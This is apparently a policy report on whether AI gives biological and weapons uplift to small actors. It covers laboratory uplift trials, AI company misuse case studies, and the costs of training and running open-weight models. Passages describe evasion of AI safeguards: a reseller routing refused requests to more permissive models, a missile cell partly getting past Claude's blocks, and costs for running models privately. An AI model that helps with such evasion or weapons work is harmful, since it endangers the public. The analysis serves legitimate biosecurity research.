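The 2001 attacker, if the FBI identified the right man, needed no advice. Trained scientists who have access to a laboratory but experience in the wrong field fall between him and Aum, and they might gain the most from AI. Brent and McKelvey criticize existing tests for overlooking that AI can help people who are already skilled, not only beginners. This is one of their better points, and it does not depend on Breivik. Such a scientist already has some of the practice that a novice would need years to acquire, and what he lacks is more likely to be something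 that can be explained in words.

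## Whether AI supplies the biological skill that small actors lack

Researchers can test whether AI supplies biological skill by giving untrained people a harmless laboratory task, letting some of them use AI, and comparing how many in each group succeed. So far, AI has helped untrained people a great deal with biology problems on a screen, but much less, if at all, with hands-on laboratory work. Trained scientists may have more to gain, but hardly any comparable studies have tested them.

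### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning volunteers to two groups and giving both the same task. One group can use AI and the internet, while the other has only the internet. Random assignment makes clever or careful people about equally likely to end up in either group, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI.

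Measuring how much AI helps novices requires a comparison group that works without it. In the largest laboratory trial so far, 69 per cent of the novices with AI learned to keep human cells alive over several generations, compared with 55 per cent of those without it. AI therefore accounted for at most the 14-point difference, and some of that may have been due to chance.

The task also has to be neither too easy nor too hard. If most of the comparison group succeeds, AI can raise the success rate only slightly, and if almost everyone in both groups fails, there are too few successes to compare.

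*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it finished. After a second attempt, four people with AI had finished. The paper gives a total of three for the comparison group, but its account of the separate attempts adds up to two.

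Each group had five people, so one person changes the success rate by 20 points. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with uplift but statistically inconclusive, and they judged the task too easy to measure uplift well. In an earlier version of the study, volunteers used a ChatGPT model that could handle video and sound, and it often gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none.

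### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people worked in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 sessions of four hours. Seventy-six of them had only the internet. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

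None of the participants had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, but "novice" is slightly misleading, since 81 per cent were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects. All received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but staff taught them no laboratory methods. For each task they received only a goal and had to work out the method and pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

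The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Together they resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the team registered completion of all three as its main measure of success. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). If AI made no difference, a result at least this good for the AI group would occur about three times in four (P = 0.759).

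Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
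| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The gap was largest in growing cells, where it just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended almost every session, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded at it, against 63 per cent of those without, a statistically significant difference. This result is weak evidence by itself, because comparing two groups on several tasks, in several ways, will sometimes produce a significant difference by chance.

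Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of 22. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, presumably because it counts the steps differently.) In a statistical model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81 and 96 per cent for each of the four tasks after the warm-up. These figures don't measure how much it helped. The 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who gets past an early step is more likely to be counted at the later ones.

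### What so few successes can rule out

Far fewer people finished than expected. The trial's designers planned for success rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, while specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At 27 per cent, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, but four did. A standard calculation that allows for chance puts the group's underlying completion rate below about 13 per cent, so we can be confident that mid-2025 models did not help novices as much as the forecasters expected.

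The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The plausible range for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. After the trial, the team pooled all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. Its best guess was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

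If AI doubled every attacker's chance of success, it would roughly double the expected harm, so an effect too small for this trial to detect could still matter a great deal. The finding of "no significant difference" is good evidence against a very large increase in risk, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

In some ways the trial was easier than an attacker's task would be. Participants were given a laboratory and most of their materials, did not have to hide their work, and used a virus that is simpler to make than influenza. They also never had to combine the separate tasks into a single project. In other ways the trial was harder. Participants had 156 hours in total, while Aum worked on biological weapons for six years. They could not study at home or ask anyone for help, even on an internet forum, and their incentive was an hourly wage and a bonus.

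Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the comparison group, who worked without AI, taught themselves. This gives some support to *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak et al., 2026), in which scientists at the biosecurity group SecureBio, with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so a novice's inexperience is a weak defence. But fewer than one person in five managed either of the other core tasks, with or without AI, so some basic skills are evidently much harder to pick up than others.

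### Larger gains on a screen

Also in February 2026, researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, reported much more striking results in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems to be solved on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices from subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 could program, and most did a single coding task.

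AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. They got between three and four times as many answers right, but were still wrong more than four-fifths of the time. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The odds rose from one right answer for every 19 wrong to one for every five or so.

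Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. On practical questions about virology, novices scored 5 per cent without AI and 28 per cent with it, against 22 per cent for experts. On questions about human pathogens, novices scored 10 per cent without AI and 41 per cent with it, against 31 per cent for experts. Experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 33 per cent against 25 per cent for novices with AI. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The written test results also come from only ten novices, so the direction of the differences is more reliable than the exact scores.

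AI gave no advantage in one long virology exercise, where novices scored 53 per cent with it and 58 per cent without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper on which the exercise was based, and they suspect this removed the advantage because people no longer needed help finding the information. If they are right, the result is another example of how much measured uplift depends on what the comparison group already has. But the result is hard to interpret, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

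Earlier studies found much smaller effects. RAND's 2024 exercise in planning biological attacks, the study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest mentioned earlier, found no significant improvement. In the same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people and found at most a mild improvement, which could have been chance. Better models probably explain part of the change since then. But in the earlier studies experts judged written plans or answers to open questions, whereas most of Zhang and colleagues' questions had fixed answers, so the results are not directly comparable.

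### Why screen and bench results differ

In on-screen tests, models working alone usually beat novices who were using them, by 61 per cent to 42 on one test, so the novices would often have done better to accept the model's answer. In a laboratory, the model cannot take over, so a person has to carry out each step, notice when something looks wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice.

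Novices are bad at giving a model the relevant facts and judging its answers. Experts write most test questions, using precise technical language and including the relevant facts. A beginner may not know which facts are relevant or recognise a wrong answer. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have given the model more information than their descriptions did. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

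Text is also a poor way to teach physical skills. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to find it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) reports that models often gave bad advice, including on a part of the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer. The results so far would fit the view that practical skill is the main obstacle, but the bad advice is another explanation.

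In that part, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded. According to the notebooks, many people had asked for both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones, so poor laboratory work may explain fewer of the failures than it first seemed to. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate at the physical work may therefore have been 41 per cent (12 out of 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 out of 56).

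Rodriguez and colleagues make a good case that some of the failures came from bad information. But the 41 per cent is probably too high as an estimate for everyone, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. The same figures for the internet group would also help. That group did slightly better at this task, so it must have chosen materials about as well, had better manual skills, or both.

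### Trained people may gain first

The virologist who ran Aum's biological programme and the suspected anthrax attacker of 2001 would have been too experienced to qualify for any of these laboratory trials. Trained people have practical experience, and they can also ask precise questions and notice bad answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may therefore gain more than complete novices, and that experts could use AI to move into a neighbouring field. Specialists in their own field would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting.

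If this is right, trials with novices give a late warning, because a model will have been helping more experienced people for some time before it can guide a beginner through difficult laboratory work.

A multiplier also matters more for people who already have a reasonable chance of success. If a trained person's attack has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding and a novice's has a 1 in 1,000 chance, an AI that doubles both raises the trained person's chance by ten percentage points and the novice's by a tenth of a point. Helping novices would then add more to the total risk only if they made over 100 times as many attempts. They might, since there are vastly more of them. Which group deserves more attention therefore depends on how many people in each would try, which none of the trials can measure.

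There is some evidence that AI helps trained people, but nearly all of it comes from work on paper or a screen. In OpenAI's 2024 test, half the participants were experts and half were students. The experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, though neither rise was statistically significant. More recently, Anthropic has reported clear gains among PhD-level biologists who wrote plans with its models, but even their best plans had flaws. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the best model scored 44 per cent, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities averaged 22 per cent, so even specialists could presumably learn something from the model.

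We know less about what happens when experts take the advice into the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes junior researchers who successfully edited genes with an AI agent's help, but it mentions no comparison group, and junior researchers often succeed without AI. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, covers a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory, so this limitation is not confined to novices.

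Trained people can also use specialised biological models, which analyse or design proteins and genes and which a beginner would struggle to understand. The laboratory trials with novices tested only general-purpose models. One survey counted 1,107 AI-enabled biology tools from 76 countries. It examined 57 of the most advanced and found that 61.5 per cent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Nobody has yet published a case in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and a laboratory confirmed that it worked.

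A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains why trials with experts are rare. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than students, research on something new has no agreed definition of success, and dangerous subjects need stricter oversight. Experts also differ so much that two small groups might be badly matched. One solution would be to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare the results.

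### Who has used AI for weapons-related work

AI companies have another kind of evidence, because they can see what people ask their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological research and six of conventional weapons work that the company disrupted. All five biological cases involved working scientists. The company does not claim that they meant harm, and it withholds their names and countries.

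One platform that resold access to AI was serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. A filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity, in work planned for a military research institute. Such research can lead to vaccines as well as weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and set up a system that sent refused requests to other companies' more permissive models.

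A second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters limited the researcher to the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that these gave mainly clerical help. In a third case, a customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, in state-supported programmes with medical aims. One of these researchers told Claude to keep descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports.

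One of the conventional cases resembles what people fear from small groups. A cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of over 2,000 kilometres and a third family of missiles. It used Claude in place of human software engineers, running several copies at once, one to write code, another to do research and a third to check the code. Anthropic blocked many of the requests but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic closed the accounts, the cell had built simulation software that could run without Claude.

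The table places the cases on the ladder of actors from the start of the report. It places the biological cases according to the scientists' institutions, because the scientists depended on their laboratories and money.

| Case | Help from Claude | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|
| Four biological cases with state or military links | Grant applications, editing, computer analysis | Small state or major power |
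| Bird flu researcher | Study planning, data analysis, writing | A research institution, backing unclear |
| Yemeni missile cell | Guidance software | Probably a state-backed militia |
| Russian freelancers building a drone swarm | Control and targeting software | Small cell, possibly with state money |
| Three Chinese cases and one Russian buyer | Weapons software and proposals, intelligence, procurement | Major power |

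Anthropic does not name the Yemeni cell's employer. The most likely employer is a state-backed militia, because the Houthis, which Iran supports, have long controlled most of northern Yemen. The Russian freelancers come closest to a small actor. They told Claude they had government funding, which Anthropic could not verify, and they tested their drone software in simulation and on real circuit boards. All four groups that worked directly on weapons already had expertise and access to hardware.

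These cases support the idea that trained people are the first to find AI useful for such work. They do not show how much it helped, because they have no comparison group. A scientist who gets a grant application from AI in an hour may have saved weeks, but he could have written one himself. The Yemeni case is better evidence that AI can reduce the number of specialists a group needs, at least for software, though the physical rocket seems not to have worked.

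We can learn little from the lack of lone novices in the cases, because Anthropic chose its most notable examples. Its search for biological research also included a 30-day sweep of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, which was bound to find scientists with state connections. That sweep found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A novice whose crude request was refused would be unlikely to appear as a case study, and Anthropic cannot see anyone who uses a downloaded model. The company has a commercial interest in its preferred remedy of offering advanced biology only to vetted customers, but it says plainly that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

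### How newer models change the picture

The laboratory trial tested models from the middle of 2025, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Participants got GPT-5 only on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 only on day 35. The trial therefore gives a reasonable picture of what novices could do in the summer of 2025, but is at most a starting point for estimating what they could do now.

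Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they cope better with badly written questions. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much this might matter. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials for the DNA task. If all of them had received correct advice, and 41 per cent had then succeeded in the laboratory, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12, raising the group's success rate from 16 to 32 per cent. This estimate is optimistic, for the reason given earlier, and the third core task, producing a virus, would still have stopped most people. Only 18 per cent of the AI group completed it, so unless that rate also improved, no more than 18 per cent could have finished every task.

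Newer models still struggle with some laboratory decisions. In *LabBench*, a September test from the start-up Gamow Labs, AI agents received the records of 20 real research projects and had to say what experiment to do next (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026). The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but seldom picked the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice would not know which hint to give. The marking scheme rewarded agreement with what the laboratory had actually done, so some sensible alternatives may have lost marks.

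Tests may also miss some of what makes laboratory work hard. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) points out that existing benchmarks use charts and images chosen for scientific papers. Everyday work involves failed experiments, unclear pictures and contradictory observations. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore a doubtful guide to how much a model would help someone whose experiment keeps failing.

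Automation might remove the need for manual laboratory skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes experiments in which a robot assembled DNA correctly using a program written by an OpenAI model from 2025. A group without skilled members would still need the robot, or a cloud laboratory willing to accept its order.

Anthropic's tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models, and it has added stronger safeguards as a precaution. This reflects uncertainty rather than a finding that the models are dangerous, and it concerns skilled users, for whom there is little laboratory evidence.

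The Active Site trial's co-author at METR would like to see a new trial about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, which is little for a large AI company, and it gives later trials a baseline. He adds that testing after release makes sense only if the release is at least partly reversible. A developer that learns a closed model is riskier than expected can tighten its safeguards, but people would already have downloaded an open-weight model by the time its developer learned this.

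## What it costs to train a dangerous capability and what it costs to run one

A small actor who wants a dangerous AI capability can train a model that has it, or wait until somebody publishes one and then pay only to run it. Training a leading model costs far more than any small actor has, though the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls every year. A small business can already afford to run a published model. It is unclear how many copies an attacker could afford to run or would need.

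### Why leaders get there first and others follow

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as a way of turning money into performance. It happens in two steps. Money buys computing operations, and chip prices determine how many. The operations then produce a model, and the quality of the algorithms determines how good it is. Together the steps give

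p = f(i)

where i is spending on compute, p is the model's performance on some direct test, and f is the conversion from one to the other. More spending buys more performance. The conversion also improves over time, as chips get cheaper and researchers find better methods.

In image recognition, for example, the cost of training a program to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. That is a 200-fold fall, or about 3.8-fold a year. Separate measurements of hardware prices and computing needs give nearly the same rate. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years (1.4-fold a year), and the computation needed for this task halved every nine months (2.5-fold a year). Multiplying the two gives a fall in cost of about 3.6-fold a year.

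When f rises, a developer who spends the same amount gets better performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. The old level of performance also costs less to reach, so people with less money can now afford it. This is the access effect. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) had already derived both effects for training data instead of money in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*.

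An example with invented numbers shows how the effects work together. Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train today, and the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in spending adds one point of performance, and that the $1 billion model scores 9 points.

| Training budget | Today | After 4.2 years | After 8.4 years |
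|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| $10 million | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| $100,000 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

An actor with $10 million, about what Aum Shinrikyo spent on biological weapons, can train the capability after 4.2 years. An actor with $100,000 has to wait 8.4. The general rule is

wait = log(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

The first actor needs the cost to fall 100-fold, which takes 4.2 years if it falls threefold a year. The second actor has a hundredth of the first's money, so it needs a 10,000-fold fall. That takes 8.4 years, only 4.2 years longer.

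The richest actor is always four points ahead of the poorest. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect large investors to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, while older capabilities spread to everyone else. In practice the gap may well grow. The simple version of their model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and everyone benefits equally from better methods, but leading companies have raised their spending much faster than others and increasingly keep their best methods secret.

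The model also assumes that people can use only what they train themselves. Once a developer publishes the weights, the two poorer actors in the example don't have to train anything, so they no longer have to wait 4.2 and 8.4 years.

### When staying ahead does not help

The actor with $100,000 reaches 9 points on the same date whether the leader is at 9, 13 or 20 by then. If the harm needs only 9 points, the leader's 13 protect people only if somebody can use the extra performance to stop that actor.

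Whether a harm requires a fixed level of AI capability depends on what stands in the way. To break into a bank's network, an attacker has to find a weakness the bank's defenders have missed, and this gets harder as the defenders' models improve. Better AI does not automatically make a biological attack harder, because it does not make bacteria harder to grow. Society can still make such an attack harder, for example with vaccines or checks on DNA orders.

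Pilz and colleagues draw a similar distinction between software and biotechnology. They think advanced models could find weaknesses in software before weaker models can exploit them. But they warn that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody had developed with a somewhat weaker model. Tucker and colleagues likewise say that easier access does not necessarily increase misuse, because better AI also strengthens defences.

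Leaders can also run out of room to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so further improvement has little value. If performance in the invented example could not exceed 11 points, the leader would reach that limit after 4.2 years and the actor with $100,000 would reach it after 12.6. Defenders could then no longer rely on having a better model, but Pilz and colleagues point out that a rich defender could still run more copies of an equally good one, or run them faster.

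Some capabilities may never cost close to $1 billion to train. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3, according to Pilz and colleagues. They therefore expect most, but not all, dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. If a specialised model costs $1 million to train, the actor with $100,000 waits only 2.1 years until it can afford to train one.

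How much an actor gains from a model also depends on what else he has. Tucker and colleagues note that a better recommendation system is worth more to a company with a billion customers than to one with a thousand. Similarly, a model is worth more to an attacker who has materials, equipment and practical skill.

### What training costs now

The most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, adjusted for inflation, which means it has about doubled each year. In the invented example, a leader that doubled its spending every year would be at about 15.5 points instead of 13 after 8.4 years, but the actor with $100,000 would still reach 9 points on the same date.

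These estimates cover only the final run. Before it, companies also pay for experiments, artificial training data and models they never release. Epoch AI cites a report by The Information that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, several times the cost of any single run. A competitor would not have to repeat all of this spending. Epoch AI notes that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a developer who learns this from the leaders could get the same results for a fraction of the cost. The first developer of a capability may therefore spend more than $1 billion, and the second less.

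Estimates of how fast training costs fall vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three similar ones. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the yearly fall is about fourfold. The third estimate, about threefold, is based on the prices people pay to run models, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

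*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher figure. It estimates how quickly the minimum training compute used to reach each level of capability has fallen. The result depends on how much weight each level gets, and the 60-fold figure uses the author's subjective weights. Developers who are catching up can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, and their compute totals leave out what was used to produce that stronger model.

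| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait with $10 million | Wait with $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 4.4 years | 8.9 years |
| 4-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

These waits are all for a capability that initially costs $1 billion to train, and cheaper chips would shorten them a little. Even the shortest wait is longer than the few months by which open-weight models now trail the frontier, so a small actor would almost always do better to wait for a model it can download than to save up for a training run.

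The cost of training still affects small actors, because it determines how many organisations could publish a capability. Suppose five companies can spend $1 billion on a model and 50 can spend $100 million. If the cost of training a $1 billion capability falls threefold a year, the number of companies able to train it rises from five to 50 in about two years. Attackers need only one of them to release it. Persuading five companies to hold back a dangerous model is difficult but conceivable, while an attempt to persuade 50 in many countries would probably fail.

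### Falling prices for using a model

By most estimates, the price of using models has fallen even faster than the cost of training them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds that the price of achieving a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell about five- to tenfold a year. At those rates, a task that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three to four and a half years. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any earlier transformative technology.

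How fast the price of running a model falls depends heavily on what people measure. Epoch AI finds that it falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year for different levels of performance. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or only threefold a year. None of these figures is for a dangerous task, so they are a rough guide at best to what an attacker would pay.

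Prices can also rise. In August 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek raised its price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first such increase that Mozilla records for an open model. At the rates in *The Price of Progress*, that would undo four to eleven months of falling prices. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce it, so more increases may follow. But an attacker with a modest task can probably afford several times the price, and a shortage would mostly hurt people who need a lot of compute.

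Some models can run without rented machines. *Open-weight models* lists Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer gaming graphics card matched the performance of the best models from a year earlier or less. If that still holds, a home computer can now roughly match the best closed models of late 2025, at least on benchmarks.

Small models are still much less capable than the best current models. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best model able to run on one server scored ten points below the top model on an index of general capability, and the best for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. An attacker has to use a much bigger model only if his task needs this year's performance rather than last year's.

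### What it takes to run Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026. It was then the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion weights. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but not Claude Fable 5 in tests that Moonshot ran itself. Moonshot has since released a successor, K3.1 Pro.

K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its weights at a time. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it uses 16 of 896 groups of weights, called experts. It therefore calculates each token with only about 104 billion weights, less than 4 per cent of the total. This reduces the computation but not the memory required, because the next token may use different experts and all of them have to be ready. AMD (2026), a chip maker, puts the weights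 at about 1.56 terabytes, far more than any home computer's graphics card can hold.

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a popular free program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. With Nvidia's slightly older B200, it takes at least 16. On 16 newer Nvidia chips, K3 produced 118 tokens a second for a single user, or 370 with a small helper model that guesses the next few tokens for K3 to check. Either is much faster than anyone can read. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips, according to the cloud company Hyperstack, but this is for serving many users efficiently, and one group could manage with eight.

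The cheapest way for a small actor to use K3 is to pay a company that already runs it. *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026), written for the cloud company DigitalOcean, gives a price of $15 per million output tokens. A heavy user might use 50 million tokens a month, which would cost at most $750. Renting a machine with eight suitable chips costs about $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month, so a single user pays nearly 40 times as much for a private copy. DigitalOcean sells both services and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difference.

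The price of buying the hardware is less certain. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a user's post, mentions the common assumption that K3 needs a cluster costing $100,000 or more, and proposes used servers as a cheaper alternative. A new machine probably costs several times $100,000, since that sum covers less than four months' rent at Dugan's rates. Used servers might be much cheaper, but the post is weak evidence of how well they would work.

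An attacker who wants privacy therefore has to pay for it. A company that only rents out machines sees less of what its customers do than one that runs the model for them, but it still knows who is paying. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies should verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious activity. They note that Amazon's cloud business cut off the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

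Most individuals in rich countries can afford $750 a month. A small cell could perhaps rent a machine for a week, at about $6,400. A well-funded group could rent one for years or buy its own.

Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it did not have enough computing power to run the model on a large scale. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that by publishing the weights, "you basically unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. People Moonshot would not want as customers can also rent that capacity to run the model.

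### Capability that people buy with inference

Models can often do better on a hard problem if they work on it for longer or try it many times. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that as AI progress comes to depend more on this, it favours the rich. The core of his argument, as Epoch AI restates it in a reply, is that a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but somebody has to pay for inference every time the model is used.

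Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and has 100 million users. Training then costs $10 per user. If a difficult task also takes $10,000 of inference, that cost recurs every time someone runs the task, so a million runs cost $10 billion. If the developer publishes the weights, an attacker avoids the training cost but still has to pay the $10,000. If the most dangerous capabilities also need expensive inference, open weights help small actors less than the model's quality suggests.

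Epoch AI's researcher agrees with much of this but doubts that the burden will last, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. The rule for training costs applies here too. If the price falls tenfold a year, an attacker with $100 would have to wait two years to afford the $10,000 task, and if it falls fivefold a year, just under three. Ord's argument gives good reason to expect a delay, but not permanent protection.

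The delay also depends on how much inference a harmful task takes, and some tasks need very little. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Even an individual could afford that, but the cost of inference could matter much more for a months-long project in which hundreds of agents have to cooperate.

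### How many copies each side can run

A rented machine can run several copies of K3 at once. The copies share the weights, and each needs only a little extra memory for its own conversation. Dugan estimates that one machine can hold about 40 conversations at K3's maximum length of a million tokens, or about 300 at an eighth of that length. Each copy runs more slowly when many share the same chips.

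Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and other infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, or about $3.3 billion a month. The table shows how many copies of K3 that spending and smaller budgets would pay for at Dugan's rental price.

| Monthly budget | Eight-chip machines | Copies, longest conversations | Copies, shorter conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
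| $27,800 | 1 | 40 | 300 |
| $1 million | 36 | about 1,400 | about 11,000 |
| $3.3 billion | about 120,000 | about 4.8 million | about 36 million |

The last row is a rough guide, because a company that size would not pay list prices, runs its own models instead of K3, and uses much of its compute for training. Inference was about 40 per cent of what Anthropic spent on training and running models in 2025. That share would reduce the 4.8 million copies to 1.9 million, most of which would be serving customers. Even so, the company could run tens of thousands of times as many copies as somebody with one machine.

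The total capacity for running AI agents is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on today's frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. Li and Bye (2026) summarise the estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* and warn that delays in building data centres could slow this growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per unit of computing capacity therefore rose almost 1.8-fold, a gain that renters of a single machine can share if they use up-to-date chips and software.

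For many harms, though, running extra copies of a model adds little. Somebody who wants advice on laboratory work can ask only so many questions and do only so much by hand. One copy gives him most of the benefit, and a thousand would not make cells grow any faster. The large companies' ability to run more copies therefore protects against a biological attack only if they can use it for defence, for instance to develop vaccines or detect outbreaks sooner.

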